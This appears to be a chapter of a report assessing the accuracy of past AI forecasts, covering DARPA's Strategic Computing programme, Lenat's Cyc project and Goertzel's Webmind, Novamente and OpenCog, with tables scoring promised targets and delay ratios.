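Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle and first showed it in May 1985. A camera photographed the road, a program found the edges and worked out the centre line, and the controls steered along it. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, at about 3.5 km/h, and steered using the camera for 870 of those seconds. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes, another contractor, used it for the first cross-country drive by an autonomous vehicle on a route it had chosen itself from a digital map. That November, the vehicle reached the required 20 km/h and drove round plastic dustbins that the engineers had put in its way.

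The demonstrations made progress look steadier than it was. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac confused the vision system, which might work one day and fail the next. Under some conditions, the first road-following program modelled the road as folding back under itself. Its replacement assumed perfectly flat ground. A third handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly to use. Martin Marietta had to prepare a demonstration every few months, so it chose tested components and narrow programs. One subcontractor could not test its obstacle-avoidance software in a car park because the software worked only on roads.

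The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the company's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought the engineers spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones, and in April 1988 it cancelled the vehicle, which had already cost more than $13 million. The army had no requirement for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

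The vehicle had met its demonstration targets, in one case comfortably, but was still far from able to drive 50 km across open country at 60 km/h. In 2005 several driverless vehicles finished a desert course of more than 200 km in a DARPA race. DARPA's original plan called for a vision system to be ready for reconnaissance by 1992. Counting from 1983, the delay ratio for the driving alone is therefore 22 ÷ 9, or 2.4.

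### Help for pilots and admirals

The second product, the Pilot's Associate, would advise a fighter pilot on threats, tactics, faults and changes of plan. DARPA planned a good test, measuring how well pilots fought with and without it, but did not specify what improvement would count as success, so the original forecast is too vague to score. The air force then wrote a statement of work that one of its own scientists called "almost philosophical". Two teams of contractors started in 1986, each paying half the cost, and produced some useful components, but the project ended without a working associate.

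Battle management went better, mainly because the navy wanted it. The 1983 plan called for a system of about 20,000 rules that would infer the enemy's intentions, propose courses of action, simulate the results, write the operations plan, and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. At Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, DARPA's contractors set out to build five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They installed early versions beside the command centre so that naval officers could try them on live data and ask for changes. By 1987 the first of the five, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, did in ninety minutes work that took the staff fifteen hours.

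On the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, the navy also tested a system that assessed threats to a group of ships. It was useful but could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to guess what the navy's data looked like and test the system on invented facts. Roland and Shiman count battle management as a success because it left the navy with two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. They describe the benefit fairly, but DARPA had promised much more.

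### Did hardware do better?

The table sets the main targets of both programmes beside the results when each programme ended. Unless marked otherwise, the targets are DARPA's.

| Target | Kind | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel prototype for logical inference (Japan) | Hardware | 1992 | Met |
| 1 billion operations a second | Hardware | 1986 | Met by 1988 |
| 1 trillion operations a second | Hardware | About 1990 | Missed, reached later |
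| Vision computer small enough for the vehicle | Hardware | With the vehicle | Missed |
| Machines that converse, see and learn (Japan) | Capability | 1990s | Missed |
| Recognising 10,000 spoken words from any speaker | Capability | 1992 | Met |
| Understanding short texts on one subject | Capability | 1988 | Met |
| Reconnaissance by a driverless vehicle | Capability | 1992 | Missed |
| General expert-system tool with 30,000 rules | Capability | 1993 | Missed |
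| Full battle-management system | Capability | By 1993 | Missed, two parts in use |
| Pilot's Associate | Capability | By 1993 | Too vague to score |

The builders reached two of the four hardware targets and two of the six capability targets that can be scored. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that hardware is easier to forecast. Scoring two hardware targets as met is also generous, because DARPA wanted a signal processor that could perform a billion operations a second, and the machine that had clearly passed that speed by 1988 was the Connection Machine, a more general parallel computer.

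Speech recognition was the clearest success. Carnegie Mellon's system handled 250 words from any speaker in January 1986 and 1,000 by 1987, ahead of the 1988 target. By the end of the programme, systems were handling 10,000 words. These systems relied more on statistics than on hand-written rules. The software divided speech into 48 basic sounds plus silence, and a hidden Markov model estimated which sounds had most probably produced the signal. A second model used counts of which words tend to occur together to distinguish words that sound the same, such as "right" and "write", since "turn right" occurs often and "turn write" hardly ever. DARPA's best capability result therefore came from methods closer to those that later displaced symbolic AI than to the expert systems at the centre of its plan.

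Progress in language understanding is harder to judge. Roland and Shiman write that the work beat its milestones, but they are counting vocabulary and error rates. The 1993 target, "substantive understanding of streams of textual information", was too vague for anyone to say when a program had reached it. The 1988 target, understanding paragraph-length material on a single subject, was more definite. A program met it two years early by processing navy reports about broken air compressors.

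Both successes had a fixed subject or vocabulary and a score that researchers could use to measure their progress. By contrast, the vehicle had to deal with whatever lay on the road. The general expert-system tool was also supposed to serve any user in any field, but DARPA's two contractors for it ended up tailoring systems to one customer at a time.

### Whether money explains the misses

DARPA planned to spend $95 million on Strategic Computing in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. It spent $68 million in 1985 and had about $104 million available in 1986, partly because Congress and the president were cutting the federal deficit. The programme's annual budget never reached $150 million. Some insiders blame the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more.

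The pattern of the cuts does not fit that explanation well. In 1986 the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then recovered. Yet the parallel computers were among the programme's best results, and vision and general expert systems were its worst. The cuts to computer designs may have held back the AI projects too, since the vehicle did not get some of the machines its engineers were expecting. But Roland and Shiman found that, of all the AI work, vision benefited least from extra computing power. Machines could take in the data, but nobody had a program that could interpret it as quickly and accurately as a person.

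### What happened to targets under review

Outside scrutiny tended to make the targets more modest. When DARPA's managers drafted a plan for the second half of the programme in 1987, they dropped reconnaissance in a changing environment and three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions a second. The goal for expert systems was also lowered. Frederick Hayes-Roth, of the contractor Teknowledge, wrote in a 1987 encyclopedia article that it was now 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original number. In the 1992 edition he gave no forecast of speed.

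Reviewers could also reject the measure of progress. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, asked Carnegie Mellon what it had done with three years of funding. The researchers presented figures for their progress in speech, language and driving. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement at all, because he "didn't see any new ideas". That was harsh on the speech group, whose measured progress was real and whose budget he increased. He compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the moon, which no number of rowers can do. He was right that more money would not supply the idea expert systems lacked.

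DARPA commissioned a history of Strategic Computing and wanted the right to approve the manuscript. A later office director tried to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. DARPA's support eventually ran out, and the historians finished without it. They never got full access to the agency's records, and many of their best documents came from the attics and basements of former staff. The historians' independence from DARPA makes their account more credible than DARPA's or ICOT's own, particularly where they report failures that the veterans preferred not to discuss.

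### The defenders' case

Defenders of both programmes point to the people they trained and the technology they produced. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped 120 students earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates. The programme also paid for a service that made chips from university researchers' designs, and it brought parallel computers into practical use.

These benefits were among the original aims. In its 1983 plan, DARPA described a shortage of people trained in AI and chip design, promised to encourage new courses, and expected more graduate students in the long term. It also predicted large commercial spin-offs, but it gave no figures for graduates or sales, so almost any result would have satisfied the plan. By contrast, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led Japan's Fifth Generation project, told Creative Computing in 1984 that there had been no spin-offs so far and that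 companies could pursue short-term benefits themselves. Shapiro recorded prestige as a stated goal, but nobody had said how to measure it.

Defenders of Strategic Computing most value DART, a program that helped the military plan the loading and movement of supplies. By some accounts, its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. But DART was not in the 1983 plan and DARPA added it later, so its success is not evidence that the plan's forecasts about driverless scouts and electronic co-pilots were accurate.

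## Cyc: forty years of dated plans

Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation also brought money to Cyc, the longest-running attempt to build general intelligence from hand-written rules. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Ten years later the project became a company, Cycorp, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. He kept publishing dates for Cyc or giving them to journalists, so the record shows how his forecasts changed over decades of work on the same system.

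### Two programs that ran dry

Cyc grew out of Lenat's disappointment with two earlier programs. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 critical history of the project, describes both. The first was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to look for a slightly broader concept whenever a concept had very few examples. AM worked through a list of tasks, most promising first, and added each new concept to its stock. While Lenat watched and named the results, it arrived at the whole numbers, the primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it fell back on elementary arithmetic and stopped.

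Lenat first explained AM's limits by counting its heuristics. Each discovery had drawn on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries, so 250 heuristics would yield roughly 250 discoveries. To get further, AM would have had to invent its own heuristics, which it did badly. It stored mathematical ideas as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one of these often produced another sensible piece of mathematics, but a small change to a heuristic nearly always produced nonsense.

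Lenat wrote his next program, EURISKO, in a language that made heuristics easier to vary. It won a war-game tournament in 1981 with a very odd fleet, though Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win. He also had to stop the program from crediting one of its rules with other rules' discoveries. But EURISKO stopped producing discoveries too, because its rules for inventing rules were also limited in number.

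Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw on everything else they know. A doctor can think of an infection as an invasion and borrow ideas from military tactics. A program would therefore need broad everyday knowledge before it could keep discovering things by itself.

This was a reasonable guess, but nobody else could check it. In 1984 the researchers Ritchie and Hanna complained that Lenat had described AM too vaguely to show which of its parts produced the results. He never published the code of either program. Much of the intelligence may have come from Lenat himself, who chose the starting concepts and recognised which results were interesting. If so, giving the machine more knowledge would not necessarily replace him.

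### How Cyc is meant to work

Expert systems of the 1980s made strange mistakes outside their subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles if a user told it the car had reddish spots. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues attributed such mistakes mainly to a lack of everyday knowledge in *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006), such as the facts that wet metal may rust and that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

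Cyc's staff write down common-sense knowledge one statement at a time, in a formal language. "Dogs are mammals" becomes (genls Dog Mammal), which places the collection of dogs inside the collection of mammals. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave a better example of the knowledge the project was meant to capture: "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts." No encyclopedia or children's book says this, because readers already know it, and anyone who said it aloud would sound confused or insulting. Lenat therefore saw no way to collect such statements from existing texts, so somebody had to think of each one and type it in.

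The statement about noses is also true only by default, since it fails in total darkness and during heart surgery. Cyc's staff attach each assertion to a context that lists its assumptions. Here, the assumptions are that there is enough light and that everyone present is more or less healthy.

The inference engine is the program that combines assertions. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) illustrated it with a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. In an ordinary expert system, "doctor" and "asks" have no meaning, and a person has to add every exception by hand. In Cyc, whoever enters the rule must also state that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, and the entry for communication already lists the conditions that the listener understands and the speaker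 wants to get the message across. Querying also depends on accurate memory. The engine negates each of these conditions to produce exceptions that nobody typed in. The patient may have misunderstood the question, wanted to hide the truth or remembered wrongly.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, observed that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised this plan for formalising the world. Beyond the logic, Lenat expected Cyc to learn by reading once it was large enough, and he often compared it to a pump that needs priming. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to make sense of ordinary text. It would then need less and less help, and once it had reached the limits of what people know, it would carry out experiments.

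Lenat argued that the work had to start by hand because reading and learning both require knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A program that doesn't know how police and demonstrators usually behave can't tell which group "they" means, so it can't learn from the sentence. Lenat saw no way around this except to type in about a million statements first.

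### What the 1985 plan promised

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned two phases, followed by products if the project succeeded. In the first phase, they would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, one of each type. Lions and tigers counted as the same type, but cheese and cheesemaking did not. They would also encode what a reader had to know already to understand the articles. For example, an article on coke, the fuel, doesn't explain that people make it only because they value it more than the coal it is made from.

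In the second phase, from 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained staff would add the remaining 99%, about 30,000 articles. They would copy the closest existing entry and edit it, for example using the pewter entry as the model for another alloy. Most articles were a single paragraph, and the planners thought one person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, the work would take 150 person-years, or 30 people for five years.

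The estimate of 150 person-years covered only the people entering data, not the whole project. Lenat's own team expected to write the first 1% of the articles and half of the common-sense knowledge, at a much slower rate. Accounts of another estimate, from 1986, differ. One gives 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, while another gives at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The upper figure of 2,000 person-years is a reason for caution because it exactly matches the total Cycorp later reported.

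Unusually for the period, the 1985 plan also included criteria for failure. It called for rethinking the entire project if the 400 sample articles weren't within reach after a few years, and for "serious replanning" if the team was not even close to finishing the encyclopedia after about a decade.

This plan set no date for learning by reading. It included reading as a way to catch up if the staff fell behind and a language program could be made good enough to "read" some of the remaining articles. Ten years later, Lenat wrote that the original idea was to write a million axioms by hand as a critical mass, then begin reading and learning in the mid-1990s. He may well have thought so in 1984, but he did not commit to it in the published plan.

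### How the date for learning moved

The first firm date came around 1990. In *CYC*, a midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might conclude within five years, and Liu reads them as expecting to prime the pump by 1995. According to Liu, they had about a million assertions at the time of the report, which they took to be 0.1% of common sense, and they thought priming the pump would take 10% to 50%. On those figures, they needed at least 100 million assertions, which meant increasing the total at least a hundredfold in five years.

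In 1991 the journalist Paul Wallich reported that Cyc would pick up knowledge more easily by reading than from its staff once it had about 10 million facts, a much lower threshold than before. By Lenat's "hopeful reckoning", it would reach that point in 1994 or 1995.

In 1995 Lenat reported roughly a million axioms and 100,000 concepts. The total was no higher than in 1990, partly because the team had moved everything into a new formal language. He wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support reading and learning, and that "our hopes" for both in the next ten years were "very high". Liu treats this as a forecast that Cyc would start learning on its own by about 2005. Lenat's wording is softer, since he expressed hopes and did not commit to a deadline.

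By 2001 Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, and Lenat was planning to let the public add more over the internet. He told journalists that Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows. He expected that by around 2011 it would have read everything there was to read and talked to everyone willing to teach it, and could then learn more only by experiment. To reach 100 million in six years, the number of assertions would have had to double every year, but it had grown by only about half in total over the previous six years.

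According to reports from 1997 and 1998, Lenat also expected a generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025. In 2016 he stopped describing Cyc as about to take off and spoke instead of its "doneness". He said that what remained to be added was mostly specific to fields such as finance or oncology.

| Made | Forecast | Kind | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded | Input | 1993 | Not met, team changed the target | At least 5.1 |
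| 1986 | Cyc complete with 250,000 rules or somewhat more | Input | No date | Not complete with 100 times as many | None |
| 1990 | Cyc able to learn largely by reading | Capability | 1995 | Met late by others using other methods | About 6 |
| 1991 | 10 million facts | Input | 1995 | Met late by the project, between 2001 and 2016 | 2.5 to 6.3 |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for reading and learning | Capability | 2005 | Too vague to score | None |
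| 2001 | 100 million assertions | Input | 2007 | Not met, about 30 million in 2022 | At least 3.5 |
| 2001 | Everything people know learned, experiments next | Capability | 2011 | Not met | At least 2.5 |
| 2016 | Common-sense core essentially done | Capability | 2016 | Too vague to score | None |

Neural networks, rather than Cyc, reached the goal of the 1990 forecast. By about 2020, language models had learned a great deal of general knowledge from text that nobody had translated into logic. For Cyc itself, the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2. The 2001 forecasts have lower minimum ratios because they are more recent.

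Lenat's estimate of how long Cyc would need before it could start learning by itself did not shrink as the work went on. In 1990 he estimated five years, and in 1995 about ten. In 2001 he again estimated ten years, this time for Cyc to absorb what people know. In 2016 he called the system done but did not say that it had started to teach itself.

### The rules arrived and the learning did not

Cyc did grow, reaching 15 million rules by 2016, according to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*. A count for 2017 gives about 24.5 million rules and assertions, though most of that increase probably comes from counting different things. By January 2022 the total had passed 30 million, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system*. It had been one million in 1995, so it doubled every five and a half years on average.

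On this evidence, Lenat's theory failed the only numerical test that he set in advance and the project reached. Cyc passed the break-even point of 10 million, but its staff kept entering knowledge. Supporters can answer that 10 million was a guess, and the real threshold may be higher. But the stated requirement had already ranged from a million to several hundred million, and the theory makes no prediction if its threshold can always be raised.

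Lenat called the exact number of assertions in Cyc a red herring. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. One general rule, that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a special case of the other, can replace a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A well-designed knowledge base may therefore be smaller than a bad one. Lenat was right, so the large totals in later publicity are a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc contains.

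The totals are also hard to reconcile with Lenat's figure for the work involved. In a 2022 retrospective, he wrote that encoding a rule took about 80 minutes, including consulting experts and testing it. At that rate, 30 million rules would take 40 million hours, or around 20,000 years of full-time work. Cycorp reported about 2,000 years. Most of the 30 million must have taken much less time per rule, perhaps because they were simple facts such as "surgeons are doctors" or were generated by software.

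The 2,000 person-years are also hard to reconcile with other figures. Lenat counted 100 person-years up to 1995, so Cycorp would have needed an average of 86 people for the next 22 years. Wood, in *The Cost of Common Sense*, found that the company had 54 employees when it was ten years old. Perhaps the staff grew later, or the 1995 figure left out part of the work. Liu's estimate of $200 million comes to exactly $100,000 per person-year, so it may be no more certain than the person-year figure.

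### Was it only a matter of typing?

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues assumed that AI had understood enough about representing knowledge "for many years", and that the remaining work was mostly drudgery that nobody had sat down to do. Their later changes to Cyc are evidence against this. They had started with frames, which are forms with slots to fill in, such as "colour: grey" for coke. Frames proved awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or "Israel believes the US wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", so the team replaced them with a much richer logic. The team also dropped its numerical ratings of how certain each assertion was, because dozens of people were making them up and the results clashed.

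The 1985 plan had said that if the language kept needing additions, as it did, this would signal "a fundamental redesign". To their credit, Cyc's builders carried one out. But anyone who had accepted the original assumption would have expected the project to spend most of the ten years entering knowledge.

Speed was another difficulty. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat described logical inference as a mechanical procedure that can reach the same conclusions a person would. A general procedure is far too slow when it has millions of assertions to choose from, so Cycorp wrote special-purpose engines, each fast on a narrow type of problem. It had two engines in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. The company switched off the most general engine in 2010 because the system ran faster without it.

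Lenat's retrospective presents this history as a success. He counted about 150 technical obstacles and said that the team had cleared them by 1990 and then had only to add knowledge. That claim makes the forecasts look worse. If Cyc lacked only knowledge in 1990, it should have shown some sign of learning by reading once its knowledge base was thirty times as large. If unsolved problems remained, the five-year forecast rested on a mistaken view of how far the project had come.

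### Liu's verdict and the case against it

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. After forty years there is no evidence that it has general intelligence, and its known commercial uses are ordinary expert systems and data integration, much like what Oracle and IBM sell.

Cycorp did not fail as a company. Wood said that most venture capitalists would have written off the investment or demanded that the chief executive be fired, and that Cycorp avoided this by selling services to pay for its research. Liu guesses that about half its money came from the military and intelligence agencies before 2010, and that all of it has come from commercial customers since 2016. According to WIRED, Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and a leaked document suggested that the National Security Agency had tried using it to spot terrorist threats.

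Cyc had paying customers, so it was useful to somebody, but that doesn't show they were paying for its common sense. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The system was supposed to give its reasons for each patient it chose, which is an advantage in medicine. But the developers first had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface. Conventional expert systems needed the same kind of preparation, and Cyc was meant to make most of it unnecessary.

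Cyc survived, but Lenat and Guha had also expected it to do far better in the market. Around 1989 they looked forward to a time, about the year 2000, when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, defended Cyc on different grounds. In a 2023 paper, he and Lenat argued that language models produce plausible text that may be false, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They thought trustworthy AI would have to combine the two approaches. This is a serious argument for explicit reasoning, though its picture of what language models can't do has dated quickly. It doesn't make the forecasts any more accurate, because Cyc was supposed to become a general intelligence by reading, and Marcus and Lenat were now recommending combining it with language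 models, which had learned that way.

Lenat was right that a useful AI needs to know a great deal about the world. Wolfram agreed wholeheartedly, and language models support the claim. But Lenat was wrong about where the knowledge could come from. In 1995 he wrote that statistics do not settle whom "they" refers to in the sentence about the demonstrators, and that other approaches to language and learning would probably never scale up. Language models trained to predict the next word now handle such sentences routinely. Programs turned out to be able to start learning from text before they understood it, so hand-coding was not the only way to supply the knowledge.

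He had allowed for this possibility at the end of the same article, where he asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked Cyc's common sense. He answered that nobody knew and that the question would be "settled empirically".

### What Cycorp kept to itself

Liu found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark, so nobody outside the company can say what share of everyday questions it answers correctly or how often it presents a wrong answer as certain. The most useful missing experiment would test Cyc on a customer's problem with and without its store of common-sense statements, to show whether forty years of adding to that store made any difference to the results.

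Cycorp released a small part of its knowledge base to the public as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017, saying that people were confusing it with the full Cyc. A larger version for researchers was available until around 2019, but most of the public documentation had disappeared by 2016. Cycorp's own list has several papers from 2006 alone, so Liu overstates the case in saying that academic publishing nearly stopped after 1995. Liu's stronger criticism is that the papers mostly describe ways of putting knowledge into Cyc and seldom describe its output.

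Cycorp's secrecy also makes the best sign in Cyc's favour hard to interpret. Liu calculates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. The cost could have fallen because Cyc had begun to help add to its own knowledge, or because the staff had turned to customers' business rules, which are usually already written down. Cycorp has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

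A takeoff would be hard to hide, however. A program that could learn by reading would have the whole internet to work on, and its knowledge base would soon be larger than anything its staff could enter by hand. Cyc's published total doubled from 15 million in 2016 to 30 million in 2022, which was slightly slower growth than over the previous two decades.

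## Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog: forecasts that depended on funding

Lenat wanted to fill a program with everyday knowledge before having it learn for itself. Ben Goertzel, who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science, wanted to start with the program's ability to think. He planned to combine logic, evolutionary search and other methods in one program and then teach it like a child. Since the late 1990s he has pursued this plan through four systems, called Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon.

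Goertzel's projects were usually short of money. In 2008 he wrote that, as far as he could recall, every projection he had made of human-level AGI from his own work had assumed adequate funding.

### Webmind, "almost there" twice

Goertzel and five friends founded Webmind Inc. in 1997 to build and sell a thinking machine, and hoped to fund the work by predicting the financial markets from the news. A week after the company closed, Goertzel told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). His design treated a mind as many small programs, called agents, which look for patterns in the data and in one another and can create new agents. A version he wrote in 1994 mostly used up the computer's memory.

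The first forecasts were short-term. *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), a hostile blog post, quotes an early promise by Goertzel to put a prototype on his website in mid-1997. He had started writing that version of the program only in April.

By 1999 the company had separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and motivation, and they were beginning to work together. Goertzel recalled, "We thought we were almost there." Then the agents' growing complexity strained the software so much that the Brazilian office rewrote its core from scratch. The team also found that the program learned language poorly by extracting patterns from text, so it added rules written by linguists and began designing a "baby" that could learn by interacting with people.

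At the end of 2000, with nearly all the code written, the team was "almost there" again and ready to start teaching. It finished version 0.5 a few weeks later and found two problems. The program had hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for serious teaching. It was also too slow to run the experiments needed to find good settings.

One engineer then rewrote the most critical parts of the 750,000-line system in about 5,000 lines of a faster language. This gave Goertzel "a whole new burst of optimism", and he called the program a three-quarters finished thinking machine. That may have been a fair estimate of how much of the code was finished, but the team still had to make the program fast enough, tune it and find out whether it could learn from a teacher, which was the only real test of the design.

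According to a notice from Webmind Inc., the company planned to complete the program in mid-2002 and intended it to show "true human-level intelligence". Webmind ran out of money before then. The technology market crashed, a foreign media company withdrew from an investment after eight months of negotiation, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel's own forecast that month, in *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), was more modest. He predicted a first version within 18 to 24 months if the remaining team found funding. It would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, but would be "significantly stupider than humans overall". He thought a version that could compete with people might follow a couple of years later, around 2005, and that the program would by then be able to rewrite its own code.

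### A forecast for every budget

The remaining team soon asked for donations through the Real AI Institute (2001). If it received $500,000 by the end of August, it expected to put a "baby digital mind" online by the end of March 2002. The money would support two scientists and a dozen software staff for a year.

Webmind's successor, Novamente, began in 2001 as a spare-time project, so the funding apparently never came. The blog post *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (SFAM, 2006) relayed a report that Novamente planned to reach human-level AI in six years with "proper funding". The plan called for an artificial infant living in a simulated world by 2007, a system equivalent to a young child by 2009, and a system that could reason abstractly and speak complex English by 2014 at the latest.

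In a talk the next year, *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) said that Novamente could reach AGI in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He suggested 2020 for the field as a whole, partly because it had "a nice ring to it". He warned that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. Novamente had only recently got three full-time staff. Its simulated agent walked awkwardly and was learning to play fetch, and the team was testing whether the agent remembered that a hidden object still existed.

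In 2008 Goertzel estimated that OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, would take three to ten years to reach human-level AGI. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design worked. If all went well, as little as $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results within three years, and volunteers might even reach the goal without funding. He admitted that he had not calculated the dates rigorously. He would still think the work about equally worthwhile if they were wrong by a factor of five, but would hesitate if they were wrong by a factor of ten. Five times his upper estimate is fifty years, so the dates can't have mattered much to his decision to do the work.

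Two more forecasts appear in funding proposals that the US Justice Department released with the papers of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, who gave Goertzel some money. In *AGI Toddler Project*, a 2011 draft, Goertzel and Yu proposed to reach roughly the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old by 2015 for $3 million. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, Goertzel (2013) asked for $80 million and 80 staff to reach human-level AGI in eight years, which he called "an eminently reasonable near-term development goal".

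| Made | Forecast | Condition | Did the money come? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2001 | Webmind complete by mid-2002 | None stated | Ran out in 2001 | Not met |
| April 2001 | First working version in 18–24 months | Funding for the remaining team | No | Untested |
| 2001 | "Baby" Webmind online by March 2002 | $500,000 by August 2001 | Apparently not | Untested |
| 2006 | Human-level AI in six years | "Proper funding" | No | Untested |
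| 2007 | AGI possible in five years | Enough funding, and everything going right | No | Untested |
| 2008 | Human-level AGI in 3–10 years | Adequate funding, perhaps $1.5–10 million a year | Not before 2018 | Untested so far |
| 2011 | Toddler-level AGI by 2015 | $3 million over four years | No | Untested |
| 2013 | Human-level AGI in eight years | $80 million | No | Untested |

Only one forecast in the table has a verdict, and it was an ordinary company schedule. Under this report's rules, the others count neither for nor against Goertzel. But OpenCog also published a timetable that did not depend on new funding.

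### How OpenCog was meant to work

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a shared graph called the Atomspace, with points for things and ideas and links for the relations between them. One link can join any number of points, so a single link could record that a dog chased a ball into a garden. Each item has a probability and a measure of confidence. The statement "swans are white" may have the same high probability after two sightings as after two thousand, but its confidence should be higher after two thousand. Each item also has a short-term importance rating, which governs how much processor time it gets, and a long-term one, which governs whether it stays in memory.

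Goertzel and Yu list the main methods that read from and write to this store. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw conclusions from uncertain statements. MOSES learns procedures by a kind of evolution, generating many small programs, scoring them on a task and using the best to guide the next generation. A third component divides attention among items in the store, using rules borrowed partly from economics. A separate system called DeSTIN handles vision. Other components blend old concepts into new ones, or replay remembered and imagined scenes in an internal simulation.

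Any of these methods would fail alone on a large problem, because there are too many combinations to try. If 1,000 facts could be relevant at each step of a five-step argument, there are 1,000⁵ possible arguments, or a million billion. If the attention component can pick out the ten most promising facts at each step, only 100,000 remain. Similarly, when MOSES has too many candidate programs to test, the logic component might use past experience to rule most of them out. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy", and his case for the design depends on it. If the attention component discards the one fact that matters, or the logic component can't narrow down the programs any better than MOSES can, combining the methods only adds their computing time together.

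By 2013 some of the separate parts had proved useful. Customers had used MOSES to find patterns in genetic and business data, and government agencies had used the language tools. But Goertzel had said in 2007 that such consulting work did not "get to the essence" of general intelligence, and that no customer wanted to pay for the long job of building a system that understands itself.

The OpenCog team had barely tried combining its methods. In March 2011 MOSES was connected to OpenCog, but the characters in virtual worlds did not use it to learn behaviour. The team left getting MOSES and PLN to learn from each other's results to the last release in a two-year plan. It was therefore scheduling human-level AGI before it had seen its two main methods help each other. Webmind had already run into one problem with this approach, because its modules ran together but nobody could tune them.

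### The 2011 roadmap

OpenCog published a twelve-year timetable that ran from characters in virtual worlds to "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021. OpenCog's *Roadmap* (2011) set out the first two years in detail, with version 1.0 due on 31 December 2012. It described most of these milestones as "achievable given current funding", with exceptions mainly in vision and language. The longer timetable did not require more money, though more could speed it up somewhat.

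OpenCog also warned that if the ideas behind the design were "profoundly incorrect or incomplete", the timeline "may be substantially revised and extended". This was candid, but it can't count as a condition for scoring the forecast, because no builder could ever be wrong if a flawed design left a forecast untested.

Times in the table run from March 2011 to the end of each stage's last year. The delay ratios apply to OpenCog and its successor and are lower limits as of December 2026.

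| Due | Promised | State of the project | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Toddler-level characters in virtual worlds, simple English dialogue | Research prototypes | At least 8.6 |
| 2014 | "A complete, integrated proto-AGI mind" | Many algorithms partly written | At least 4.1 |
| 2016 | Characters that pick up language and knowledge from people, humanoid robots working outside the lab | Missed | At least 2.7 |
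| 2018 | An artificial scientist running a small biology laboratory, a household robot, a virtual assistant | Missed | At least 2.0 |
| 2021 | Human-level AGI | Missed | At least 1.5 |
| 2023 | Advanced self-improvement | Missed, system being rewritten | At least 1.2 |

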